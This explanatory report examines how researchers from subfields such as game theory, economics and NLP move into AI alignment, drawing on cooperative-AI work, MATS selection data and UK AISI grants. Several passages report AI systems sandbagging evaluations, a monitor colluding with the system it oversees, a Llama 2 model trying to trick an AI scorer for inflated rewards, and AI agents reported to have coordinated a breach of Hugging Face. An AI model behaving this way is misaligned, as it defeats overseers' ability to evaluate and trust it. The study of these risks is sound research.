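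The researchers demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They trained one to follow the American practice of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and the other to follow an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. GPT-4 Vision described each traffic scene to both models, which then chose what to do. The trained models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The gap is far too large to be chance, but the researchers had more or less built it in by teaching the models opposite rules. The experiment is more useful as an illustration that two models can each follow their training and still block an emergency vehicle.

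Hammond and colleagues illustrate conflict with GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which 15 language models managed a shared fishery, pasture or pollution limit. The best models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. For collusion, they cite German petrol stations, which began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. Algorithms can learn that keeping prices high is profitable, even if nobody intends them to collude.

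### A program that cooperates with its copy

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of conflict. Suppose two companies' AI agents each decide whether to cooperate, perhaps by sharing useful data, or to defect by withholding it. Each agent gets a higher payoff by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

| | Other agent cooperates | Other agent defects |
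|---|---|---|
| **Your agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Your agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each agent gets a higher score by defecting, whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the result can change if each company submits a program that reads the other's source code before choosing. *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) describes his program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both companies submit it, each gets 3. If one switches to any other program, the unchanged program defects, so the company that switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

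Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because no program can get a payoff of more than 1 against one that always defects. The cooperative equilibrium is fragile, because if one company adds a blank space to its code, the two programs no longer match and both defect.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) studies programs that choose their moves based on each other's simulated behaviour. One cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs play each other, they start a chain of nested simulations, but each level has a 5% chance of ending the chain, so it lasts about 20 levels on average. A program that always defects against this one gets 5 in the 5% of cases where it cooperates outright and 1 in the rest, for an average of 1.2, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation. With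 three players the method fails, because each simulation starts 1.9 more on average and the total can grow without limit.

Program equilibrium can both help and hinder alignment. With suitable programs, players can sustain almost any division of the gains that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it, including divisions that hurt people outside the game. UK AISI notes that AI systems may be able to share code or reasoning, which would make their promises more credible than people's. It asks economists how visible agents should be to one another to encourage cooperation without encouraging collusion between an agent and its monitor.

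People may also find it hard to predict what such programs will do. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) proves that some programs we would expect to defect against each other will cooperate, and some we would expect to cooperate will defect, even when each can see exactly how the other works. The theory is hard to apply to neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that another agent couldn't easily interpret. It applies better to code that language models write. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submitted Python programs to play repeated games, and some of the programs analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it.

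### Learners that influence other learners

An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning improves its reward against the other agents as they currently behave. Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed that it should also consider what its behaviour will teach them. Under the rule in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), the first agent maximises

$$V^1(\theta^1,\ \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$$

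Here $V^1$ is the first agent's expected reward, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ are the two agents' parameters, and $\Delta\theta^2$ is the change the second agent is about to make to increase its own reward. This change depends on how the first agent behaves, so the first agent can influence what the second one learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) recounts that two such agents learned tit-for-tat when they played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each usually copied the other's last move. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, with the payoffs in the table, an agent that always defects gets 5 once and 1 nine times, for 14 in total, while an agent that always cooperates gets 30.

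In February 2025 Hammond and colleagues wrote that nobody had really transferred these methods to language models. By October, *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reported doing so in several simple repeated games. In some games the shaping agent guided the other towards an outcome that was good for both, but in others it steered the other agent's learning towards whatever gave the shaper the highest payoff. A developer therefore can't assume that an agent good at shaping others will use the skill to cooperate.

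Agents trained together may also learn habits that strangers don't share. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presents about 85 scenarios that test how agents cope with unfamiliar social situations.

*CoopEval* (2026) is a benchmark that gives language models mechanisms to help them cooperate. In one version, the players meet repeatedly without knowing which round is the last, because a player who knew could defect in that round without being punished. Other versions let players build a reputation, hand their decision to a mediator, or sign a contract. The models propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on which to use.

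A contract can solve the prisoner's dilemma, but only if someone can enforce it. Suppose each company promises to pay the other 2.5 whenever the other's agent cooperates. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each still gets 3. If only one cooperates, the defector keeps 2.5 of its 5 and the cooperator gets 2.5 instead of nothing. Each agent now does better by cooperating, getting 3 instead of 2.5 if the other cooperates and 2.5 instead of 1 if the other defects.

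### Economists and the unknown agent

Mechanism design is the choice of rules that lead self-interested participants to produce the result you want. Auctions are the best-known example. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, apply it to AI systems whose preferences and abilities are both unknown. They use the fact that a system can perform below its ability on a test but not above it.

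This matters for sandbagging, where a system deliberately does badly on an evaluation. Suppose a developer tests a system and then decides how much freedom to give it. If more capable systems are also better aligned, the developer can give them more freedom, so they have no reason to hide their ability. In the game-theoretic model, the developer then does as well as if the system's abilities and aims were known. If more capable systems are worse aligned, the developer would restrict them more, so they would pretend to be weak. Testing is then useless, and the best policy is to give every system the same freedom.

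In another example, a weak AI monitor oversees a stronger system. People want the system's action to match a number between 0 and 1 that the monitor can't see, and their loss is the square of the error. With probability $p$ the system aims 0.3 too high, and otherwise it aims correctly. The monitor can tell whether the system is aiming too high, but it prefers actions that are 0.1 too high.

If the monitor can only approve the system or impose a fixed default, it approves in both cases, because the default would usually be further from what it wants. The average loss is then $0.09p$. If the monitor can set the system's rewards, it makes the system take the monitor's preferred action every time, and the loss is always 0.01. Setting rewards is therefore better than simple approval only if $p$ is above $1/9$ (about 11%). A middle option, in which the monitor sets upper or lower limits on the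 system's actions, is best when $p$ is between about 9% and 12%.

Bergemann and colleagues also found a way to remove the monitor's bias without knowing its exact size, as long as people know its maximum size. The monitor reports the system's bias, and the report determines which reward schedule applies. If the monitor lied, the schedule would sometimes give the system an incentive to take an extreme action, which would hurt the monitor more than the lie helped it.

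All this assumes that the monitor can diagnose the system correctly and that the system responds to rewards as the model predicts. The researchers call the paper preliminary. Their analysis is also static, and they acknowledge that long tasks, in which a designer might change the rules partway through, need a different treatment.

Bergemann and Morris's work is a fairly clear case of economists entering alignment. In its research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute had asked whether robust mechanism design, which they helped develop in 2005, could make safety methods depend less on assumptions about what an AI system can do. The institute then funded both of them. According to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, their project will also study how a system's behaviour adapts to its user over time, and whether designers could shape behaviour by choosing what the system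 remembers.

Bergemann is still an economics professor at Yale and Morris at MIT, so they may not work mainly on alignment. But an agent that can hide its abilities and then disobey is a new problem for them, so they haven't just relabelled old work. Koh is affiliated with both Columbia and Google DeepMind. Other economists have taken up related questions, including Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, who study in *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* how to test an AI system before trusting it with a task, using the possibility that it can't tell a test from real use.

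In 2026, groups of AI agents secretly coordinated and breached the AI company Hugging Face. An economist linked the incident to the problem Bergemann and colleagues study in the Knowledge Problem post *what transactive energy already knows*, and said their paper had gone viral. This is a sign that demand for such work is growing, but it doesn't show by how much.

### The foundation, the laboratory and their people

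The Cooperative AI Foundation published Hammond and colleagues' report and runs a fellowship for doctoral students. The fellowship received 177 applications for 2025 and 240 for 2026. The foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* profiles 16 fellows, and its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* profiles 14.

Seven of these 30 people mention game theory in their profiles. Eight mention MATS or the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which suggests that a good number were already involved in alignment before the foundation chose them. The rest have varied backgrounds, including pure mathematics, statistics, cognitive science and human-computer interaction. The profiles are short and focus on current interests, so they are weak evidence of where the fellows came from.

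Two of the 2025 fellows belong to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University, and a third had been a visitor there. The Cooperative AI Foundation also supported a three-month programme for ten researchers in Cape Town, according to its article *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, leads FOCAL and supervises its two 2025 fellows. Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind published on social dilemmas between learning agents in 2017 and co-wrote the founding paper on cooperative AI in 2020. Jakob Foerster, who led the first work on opponent shaping, is now at Oxford and supervises two of the 2026 fellows. Leibo and Foerster were studying games between learning agents before anyone proposed cooperative AI as a field, so their existing research seems to have become relevant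 to AI safety without their switching topics.

### Is this alignment research?

One objection is that none of this is alignment research, because well-aligned agents can still harm one another. Dafoe and colleagues partly agree in cooperative AI's founding paper. They say that aligning a machine with its owner is "largely outside" the field, which takes agents' preferences as given. They call alignment a "vertical" problem between a person and a machine that serves them, and cooperation a "horizontal" one between parties whose wishes all count. Hammond and colleagues exclude alignment from their report's scope because it arises even with a single system.

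The examples also fit the objection, because better alignment with trainers or owners wouldn't have helped in either case. Each model in the driving experiment pulled over the way its trainers had taught it to, and an agent that defects in the prisoner's dilemma may be doing what its owner wants.

Hammond and colleagues reply that alignment is not enough for safety, and that people can be drawn into conflicts that leave them all worse off. This is a good reason to fund the research, but it doesn't make it alignment research. Alistair Letcher, one of the 2026 fellows, considers aligning AI with humanity less pressing than aligning AI's owners with everyone else.

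Several alignment methods depend on more than one AI system. Debate needs opponents who really oppose each other, and a monitor is useless if it cooperates with the system it is watching. Developers may be tempted to use a copy of a model as its monitor, and copies could have unusual ways to cooperate. Tennenholtz's program is one example, and some decision theorists also argue that an agent facing a near-copy should cooperate because the copy will probably make the same choice.

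AI overseers also give a model a new target to attack. Hammond and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to trick language models, then told it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When the scorer was presented as another language model, it tried to trick the scorer in 4% of cases, and some attempts produced a score of 1,000 on a scale with a maximum of 10. It never tried this when the scorer was presented as human. Because the training documents had introduced the idea, the 4% rate is weak evidence of how often other models would do it.

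Research on preventing an AI monitor from colluding with the system it watches is alignment research even on a narrow definition, because the developer intends the monitor to report what it sees. Research on how different people's agents should bargain counts only on a broader definition that covers the interests of everyone affected. The foundation funds both. One of its 2026 fellows plans to study the internal circuits that let agents coordinate covertly, and another will look for ways to build consensus when people delegate decisions to AI.

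## Why do some subfields convert researchers more readily?

Alignment researchers have taken many methods from explainable AI and causal inference but, on the available evidence, few of them came from those subfields. Reinforcement learning and natural language processing (NLP) have supplied both methods and researchers. Nobody has measured any subfield's conversion rate, so an explanation has to rely on careers, attitudes, published papers and what employers report about hiring.

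### Four steps into alignment

A researcher who moves into alignment usually has to hear the case for it, accept that case, find a project close to their skills, and get a job, fellowship or grant. If each probability covers only the people who got through the previous step, a subfield's conversion rate is

$$p_{\text{hear}}\times p_{\text{accept}}\times p_{\text{project}}\times p_{\text{position}}$$

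The table gives invented numbers for two subfields of 2,000 researchers each.

| Step | Subfield A | Subfield B |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the case | 80% | 50% |
| Accept it | 50% | 50% |
| Find a project | 50% | 25% |
| Get a position | 25% | 16% |
| **Conversion rate** | 5% | 1% |
| **People who move** | 100 | 20 |

Researchers in the two subfields are equally sympathetic, but A converts five times as many people. No single step differs by more than a factor of two, so a step-by-step comparison might not reveal much. Better persuasion wouldn't close the gap, because B's conversion rate would still be only 2% if everyone there who heard the case accepted it.

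Attitude surveys can explain only a limited amount of the difference in conversion rates between subfields. In Gates's interviews, 70% of reinforcement learning researchers accepted the alignment argument, compared with 42% of NLP researchers. Even if that difference is real, it would make the conversion rate in reinforcement learning only about 1.7 times the rate in NLP.

Careers don't always follow the four steps. A company that moves its NLP staff to post-training gives them a position before anyone has persuaded them of the argument. Some people skip acceptance, since Gates's interviewees who rejected the argument were about as interested in alignment work as those who accepted it. The formula is therefore more useful for finding where a subfield loses people than for estimating how many it will supply.

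A simpler explanation would be that researchers in some subfields change topics more often in general. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* found similar rates of drift in all five areas it studied, which counts against this. But those five areas match the ten source subfields only loosely, since one of them was web search and information retrieval.

### Hearing the case and accepting it

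Safety's share of the papers at the three main machine learning conferences has risen about 25-fold since 2019, according to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*. Lack of exposure to the case for alignment research is probably no longer much of an obstacle for people who attend these conferences, but it may be for neuroscientists and economists, who mostly publish elsewhere.

Some academics could accept the case for working on alignment and still not see a project, because they know little about what alignment researchers do. In Field's survey, 70% of academics knew at least a little about the alignment problem, but only 37% knew that much about scalable oversight, one of the main ways of working on it. At least 33% therefore knew something about the problem and almost nothing about scalable oversight.

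Beliefs about how far AI will go may affect how readily researchers convert. Field asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that existing machine learning methods can produce AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists. Safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and industry staff 2.29. Safety researchers also disagreed much more strongly with the claim that such AI is too far away to worry about.

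The evidence is thin. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from only seven people. It is also unclear whether people enter safety research because they expect AI to advance a great deal, or come to expect this after a few years among colleagues who do.

Beliefs about AI's future probably explain who moves into alignment within a subfield better than they explain differences between subfields. In the analysis of Gates's interviews, nobody in NLP was counted as expecting advanced AI within 50 years, yet NLP researchers showed the most interest in alignment work. Richard Sutton expects AI systems to succeed humans and still rejects much of the alignment project.

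Accepting the case for AI risk also matters when people apply for positions. MATS, a research fellowship, says in its guide *How to get into MATS* that applicants should already be familiar with models of AI risk. It wants people committed to alignment, security and responsible governance, rather than to AI careers in general. A sceptical researcher with the right skills would therefore have a harder time getting in.

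### Finding a project

Researchers can find an alignment project more easily if they already work with the models that alignment researchers study. An NLP researcher who had spent years evaluating language models could test one for deception without learning much new software, while a neuroscientist had to learn how transformers work. Robustness researchers gained the same advantage when they began studying chatbots instead of image classifiers.

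NLP interpretability researchers and the mechanistic interpretability community studied the same models but had little contact until 2023. If shared models were enough to draw researchers into alignment, NLP interpretability researchers would have been among the first to join.

Some subfields may also convert researchers more readily because they already studied an alignment problem under another name, so their researchers can start with what they know. Reinforcement learning researchers already knew about reward hacking, and economists already studied contracts and incentives. But a familiar problem probably attracts people only once somebody describes it in their field's terms. Bergemann and Morris, for example, began their alignment project only after UK AISI had put the question in economists' terms and offered grants.

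This explanation is also the hardest to separate from relabelling, because a count based on titles would record a conversion either way.

Doctoral students who want university jobs need conference papers, which limits the projects they can take on. From 2020 to 2022, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the three conferences, so students in that subfield could work on something close to alignment and still get the papers they needed. Mechanistic interpretability was riskier because most of it appeared on blogs and forums. People still entered areas with few conference papers, such as AI control, so conference acceptance probably matters more to academics than to people who want jobs at companies or safety institutes.

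Researchers respond to the rewards that venues offer. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* followed 4,181 established NLP authors and found that the share of their papers at general machine learning conferences rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025. The study estimates that an NLP paper gets 75% to 118% more citations at one of these conferences than it would at an NLP venue.

That shift came mostly from people changing where they published, and less from people changing topics. So an NLP researcher who starts publishing at ICLR has not necessarily changed topics, let alone moved into alignment.

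Language models also made much of NLP's older work obsolete, which may have pushed researchers out of the field. The publishing study can't show whether it did, because it left out 1,222 authors who had no NLP paper after 2020. It treats them as having left research, but an author who joined a company's safety team and stopped publishing would be counted the same way. NLP is also the only subfield where displacement is well documented, and it happened just as NLP researchers' own models became the ones alignment researchers study, so this one case can't show which mattered more.

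Compute needs could make researchers either more or less likely to move into alignment. Researchers who need more computing power than a university has may move to a company, where alignment jobs are common, but high costs can also keep an academic from starting an alignment project. Neither effect is obvious when comparing subfields. Learning theory needs the least compute and has supplied few alignment researchers, so low costs alone aren't enough to draw people in. In fairness research, the cost of studies with human participants may be a larger obstacle than compute, as some of Bo and colleagues' respondents found.

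### What employers want

Technical AI safety has few job openings relative to the number of people trying to enter the field. By one estimate, its workforce grew by about 100 full-time equivalents a year between 2022 and 2025. The summer 2026 MATS cohort alone drew 2,203 applicants, though some of them wanted to work on policy.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. John Teichman, who conducted the interviews and wrote the report, calls the report a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Interviewees mainly complained of a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Organisations without enough supervisors to train new researchers have to hire people who need little training.

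MATS sorts researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly on an established agenda, Connectors create new agendas, and Amplifiers manage projects and support other people's research. Organisations doing technical research strongly preferred Iterators. In an earlier round of 31 interviews, published in 2024, MATS also ranked Iterators first for large companies' safety teams and the smallest organisations, but organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers more.

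A preference for Iterators should favour researchers from subfields where people learn to run many experiments, such as reinforcement learning, NLP and adversarial robustness. It should disadvantage learning theorists and game theorists, who train mostly in proofs. The best-documented careers fit that pattern.

The preference may not last. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems take over routine experiments. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with MATS's chief executive Ryan Kidd, makes the similar point that coding agents lower the engineering skill a researcher needs. Economists and theorists, who are used to posing new questions, might then find it easier to enter the field.

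That forecast is uncertain. Interviewees also said that experienced engineers use AI tools much better than beginners do, because they can recognize bad code. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked how the 2024 findings held up, they were told that MATS hadn't formally done so.

Many jobs at the largest AI companies are not open to outsiders, whatever their subfield. Putting a safety method into a product requires senior software engineers who know the company's systems, and MATS found that companies mostly fill these roles with existing staff.

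### References and social ties

The interviewees put more trust in having worked with a candidate, or in a strong recommendation from someone whose judgement they knew, than in credentials, job interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

Application records from MATS show how large this effect might be. The outcome in MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* is whether at least one research group ranked the applicant, that is, put them on its list of people it would take.

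| Type of referee | Applicants who had one | Ranked, with one | Ranked, without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
| Academic in AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| AI or machine learning company | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Academic in another science or engineering field | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% |

An applicant with a referee at a safety organisation was nearly three times as likely to be ranked as one without. Much of this difference may reflect earlier experience, because people usually get such a referee by doing safety work. Among applicants for experimental projects who had reached the final stage, the reference was a weak predictor by itself. Using it to tell a random ranked applicant from a random unranked one would work about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 189 ranked applicants, 140 had no such referee.

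Social ties also seem to matter little for publishing, since most safety papers now come from people with no visible link to a safety organisation. They probably matter more for getting jobs, so measuring conversion by employment rather than publications would make them look more important.

Hiring through trusted references could also make early differences between subfields grow. Suppose a few reinforcement learning researchers joined safety organisations around 2017. They could vouch for their former students, and those who were hired could vouch for others. An equally talented fairness researcher would have fewer people to ask. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. A subfield could therefore convert researchers readily today partly because of who happened to move ten years ago.

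### The cost of coming from a distant field

MATS used a formula in 2026 that puts a number on the disadvantage of coming from a distant field. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the score for applicants to experimental projects as

$$\text{score} = 0.50\,m\,R + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

where $R$ is research skill, $T$ is technical skill, $S$ is soft skills such as communication, and $m$ depends on how close the applicant's experience is to the projects they applied for. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

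The formula appears on a separate website, not on MATS's own, but three details in the analyses make it very probable, though not certain, that it is genuine. The analyses refer to a staff member called Sanyu, and MATS lists someone of that name as running its applications. They describe a cohort of about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, as does MATS's *Summer 2026* page. Their offer rate of 5.7% is within the 4–7% that MATS quotes to applicants.

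Suppose an applicant scores 8 for research and 7 each for technical and soft skills, on a 10-point scale invented for this example. The total is 7.5 with direct experience, 6.9 with adjacent experience, and 5.9 with distant experience. Even perfect scores for technical and soft skills would raise the total with distant experience only to 7.4, still below the 7.5 with direct experience.

Whether experience is distant depends on the project. A neuroscientist's experience might be adjacent to interpretability but distant from red-teaming. Discounting distant experience therefore most disadvantages researchers from subfields that aren't close to any alignment agenda.

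MATS tested other multipliers and found that none would have predicted much better which applicants the research groups ranked. The test shows that the discount matches what mentors want, but not whether people from distant fields do worse research. The sample was also limited to 480 applicants who had reached the final stage, so it left out most of the people who had been rejected because their field was distant.

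MATS (2026) reports that everything in an application explained at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. Mentors may therefore be turning away people from distant subfields who would have done well, though these records don't show that they are.

The same data are some evidence against the idea that mentors mainly want engineers. When the analysts fitted the weights to the mentors' actual choices, mathematics rose from 7% of the score to 23%, and machine learning engineering fell from 17.5% to zero. These figures are rough because the skills overlap. They may also partly reflect differences between agendas, since MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* found that interpretability groups put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skill, while control and oversight groups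 valued software engineering and soft skills. Interpretability might therefore be a better route into alignment for a learning theorist than the interviews suggest.

According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, mentor groups ranked a larger share of applicants to the theory track than to the empirical track (10.9% versus 8.7%), but a slightly smaller share of theory applicants got offers (5.2% versus 6.4%). Applicants could choose several tracks, so the two sets of applicants overlap. The pattern still suggests that theorists were held back by a shortage of places rather than a lack of interest from mentors.

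Persistence also helped applicants to MATS. According to its *10.0 process & design questions*, 15.2% of repeat applicants were ranked, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. The gap was much smaller among those who reached the final stage. A subfield whose members give up after one rejection would therefore convert fewer of them, even if they were sympathetic to alignment.

### Comparing the subfields

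The last column of the table rates the evidence that researchers from each subfield have moved into alignment. It doesn't rate how useful the subfield's ideas have been.

| Subfield | Main agendas | Same models as alignment researchers? | When people or methods arrived | Evidence that people moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reward modelling, evaluation | Yes, since RLHF reached language models | From 2016–17 | Moderate: several clear careers |
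| Natural language processing | Reward modelling, scalable oversight, evaluation | Yes | From about 2021 | Moderate: careers and interviews |
| Adversarial robustness | Robustness, red-teaming, control | Yes, after years on image classifiers | Largest safety topic 2020–22 | Moderate, but hard to separate from relabelling |
| Explainable AI | Interpretability | Partly | Methods from 2018, closer contact from 2023 | Weak: most known researchers continued earlier work |
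| Computational neuroscience | Interpretability | No, but similar experiments | Methods by 2023 | Weak: a few careers |
| Learning theory | Theory, scalable oversight | Rarely | Debate in 2018, other work mostly later | Weak: a few careers |
| Causal inference | Interpretability, theory | Partly | From about 2021 | Very weak: mainly methods |
| Fairness | Reward modelling, evaluation | Often | No clear date | Very weak: few careers |
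| Multi-agent systems | Cooperative AI | Increasingly | From 2020 | Weak: most known researchers continued earlier work |
| Game theory | Cooperative AI, control | Rarely | From 2020, economists in 2026 | Weak: a few economists |

Researchers in the three subfields with the best evidence all study the models alignment researchers use, run the kinds of experiments employers want, and have worked on a problem that alignment researchers later took up. Because these advantages occur together, the table can't show which matters most.

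The exceptions suggest that contact with the alignment community and a well-described project can matter more than technical closeness, though there are only two of them. NLP interpretability researchers had the right models and experimental skills but lacked that contact, and the two groups merged late. The economists had neither the models nor the experiments, but UK AISI offered them a question framed in economic terms and the money to study it.

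The ten rows also leave out some origins. MATS lists at least eight staff who studied or worked in physics and six who studied or worked in neuroscience, but only one with a doctorate in reinforcement learning. Many of them manage research rather than do it, so this isn't a sample of alignment researchers, but it does suggest that people can enter the field from distant disciplines once somebody hires them.

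### What could mislead the comparison

Field size accounts for some of the differences. Silva's collection has 52,977 papers from machine learning conferences, 14,605 from NLP conferences and 1,708 from conferences on ethics and society. If the number of researchers were proportional to the number of papers, and the same fraction of each group moved into alignment, machine learning would supply 31 times as many people as ethics. The small number of known converts from fairness research is therefore weak evidence of a low conversion rate.

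The careers are also a biased sample, because prominent people are the easiest to trace. A robustness researcher who took a junior job at a safety organisation and published nothing would be missing, as would someone who tried alignment for a year and went back. If some subfields produce more famous people, they will seem to convert researchers more readily even when they don't.

Several things also changed at once after 2022, so nearly any of them would seem to explain the growth in alignment research. *Brainrot* estimates that generative AI was the subject of about 15% of papers at the leading conferences in 2022 and about half in 2025. Over the same few years, language models displaced much of NLP's older work, alignment papers became easier to publish, and more people came to expect powerful AI soon.

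Moves before 2022 are easier to interpret because ChatGPT can't have caused them. Reinforcement learning researchers were already working on learning from human preferences in 2017, when little alignment work appeared at the main conferences and no chatbot had threatened their subject. They had a problem they already understood, and some had colleagues who cared about alignment. This supports the explanations based on existing problems and social ties for reinforcement learning, but leaves open whether displacement mattered later for NLP.

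MATS's application records could provide a better test. Someone could label each applicant's earlier research by subfield, then compare applicants with similar scores from the same year, which would control for general changes in the field. This would show differences between subfields at the last step, but it would miss everyone who never applied, including most of the people who don't get past the first three steps.

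## What happens when funders recruit from particular subfields?

Several funders have offered researchers money to work on alignment projects close to their existing skills. The largest attempt to reach many disciplines at once drew hundreds of applications. But no funder seems to have shown that people recruited this way stay in alignment research after their funding ends.

### The Alignment Project

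UK AISI launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025. It organized the research agenda by discipline and advised readers to skip to the questions for their own field. The call for proposals, *The Alignment Project*, invited researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". UK AISI also chose areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates, so the mix of disciplines among the winners partly reflects the institute's preferences, not only which subfields were most interested.

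According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, applicants had six weeks to submit an expression of interest, but could ask for clarification only in the first two weeks. That probably suited people who already had an alignment project in mind better than economists new to the subject. Even so, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60. That is about 59% of the shortlist but at most 7.5% of all applications, which is close to the 5.7% offer rate at MATS.

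By then the fund had grown from £15 million to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. That is roughly three times what Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, gave to technical alignment projects in 2024, according to an estimate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. If all the money went on salaries and each researcher cost £100,000 a year, it would employ 135 people for two years, more than a fifth of the estimated technical workforce. The real number will be lower because grants also pay for other things.

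The 60 projects came from only eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. Selection may also have narrowed the range of disciplines, but the institute's announcement doesn't break down applicants by discipline.

The UK AI Security Institute announced the grants in February 2026 and said that the next round would open that summer. By August, the institute said on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. More than 700 applicants had been unsuccessful. At MATS, people who applied again did better than first-time applicants, so the institute may have lost some of its most promising newcomers by not inviting them back.

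### Who received the grants

The institute says the 60 projects cover mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. Public announcements describe ten projects in enough detail to sort them by their leaders' home disciplines. The institute described three of these. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four in Canada, Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two, and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026) describes one in Germany.

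| Leaders | Home discipline | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Economics | Rules and incentives for AI systems |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Physics | A training method with more predictable results |
| Yonatan Kahn | Physics | Simulated particle-physics data for studying how models learn |
| Linglong Kong | Statistics | Whether corrective training after deployment can be trusted |
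| Bei Jiang | Statistics | Estimating the rates of very rare failures |
| John Duchi, with Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Statistics and electrical engineering | What data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences |
| Ben Van Roy | Management science | A mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system |
| Zhijing Jin | Computer science | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents |
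| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Machine learning | Models that can tell when someone is testing them |
| LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit | Machine learning | An AI system with little agency and reasoning that people can inspect |

Seven of the ten projects have leaders from outside computer science, and five of those are in physics or statistics, which aren't among the ten source subfields. This sample is probably more varied than the full portfolio, because the institute chose its three examples to show the portfolio's range. The four Canadian projects may not be among the 60, since the Canadian research organisation CIFAR funds them.

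A researcher's department or project topic does not always show which subfield they came from. Van Roy works in a management science department but has published on reinforcement learning since the 1990s. Jin's project uses game theory, but her earlier research was mainly in natural language processing.

Some winners were also already in the field. All three Tübingen researchers lead groups that work on AI safety. LawZero's purpose is to build safe AI, and Ganguli appears on an earlier Open Philanthropy list of interpretability grants. Reviewers assessed proposals partly on relevance and the team's ability, which would tend to favour people with a record in alignment.

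Grants to established safety researchers can still bring in new people. The Tübingen grant will pay five researchers to work full time for two years, and some of them may be new to alignment. A funder who tracked only the named leaders would miss any newcomers.

### Refine and PIBBSS

Earlier programmes found it harder to attract people from unusual backgrounds. In 2022 the AI start-up Conjecture ran Refine, an incubator for people who wanted to develop new approaches to alignment. The PIBBSS fellowship began the same year and looked for researchers who study intelligent behaviour in fields such as biology and the social sciences. Refine's organisers reported that both had struggled, at least to some extent, to recruit from the wide range of backgrounds they wanted.

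One explanation is the advice students received. Career guidance on technical AI safety mostly listed existing agendas, which required mathematics or machine learning, and didn't mention starting a new one. A biology student worried about AI could reasonably conclude that there was nothing for them to do and never apply. This explanation is based on people's impressions of student groups, and nobody seems to have surveyed the students who stayed away.

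The response to the Alignment Project is consistent with this explanation, because UK AISI gave each discipline its own questions. But the project also offered up to £1 million, and academics could take the money without leaving their jobs. It opened almost three years after ChatGPT's release, when far more academics had reason to think about AI. Any of these differences could explain the larger response.

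It is also unclear how much the field needs researchers from unusual backgrounds. People who want more variety hope it will produce new research agendas, but most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed wanted people who could run experiments on existing agendas.

### Grants and workshops for established academics

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, recommended $15.7 million for academic alignment projects that used deep learning systems. Samuel Bowman, Yoav Artzi and Greg Durrett, who all worked on natural language processing, received grants for improving human feedback, and David Bau received one for interpretability. These grants mostly went to people whose existing work was close to the funder's agenda.

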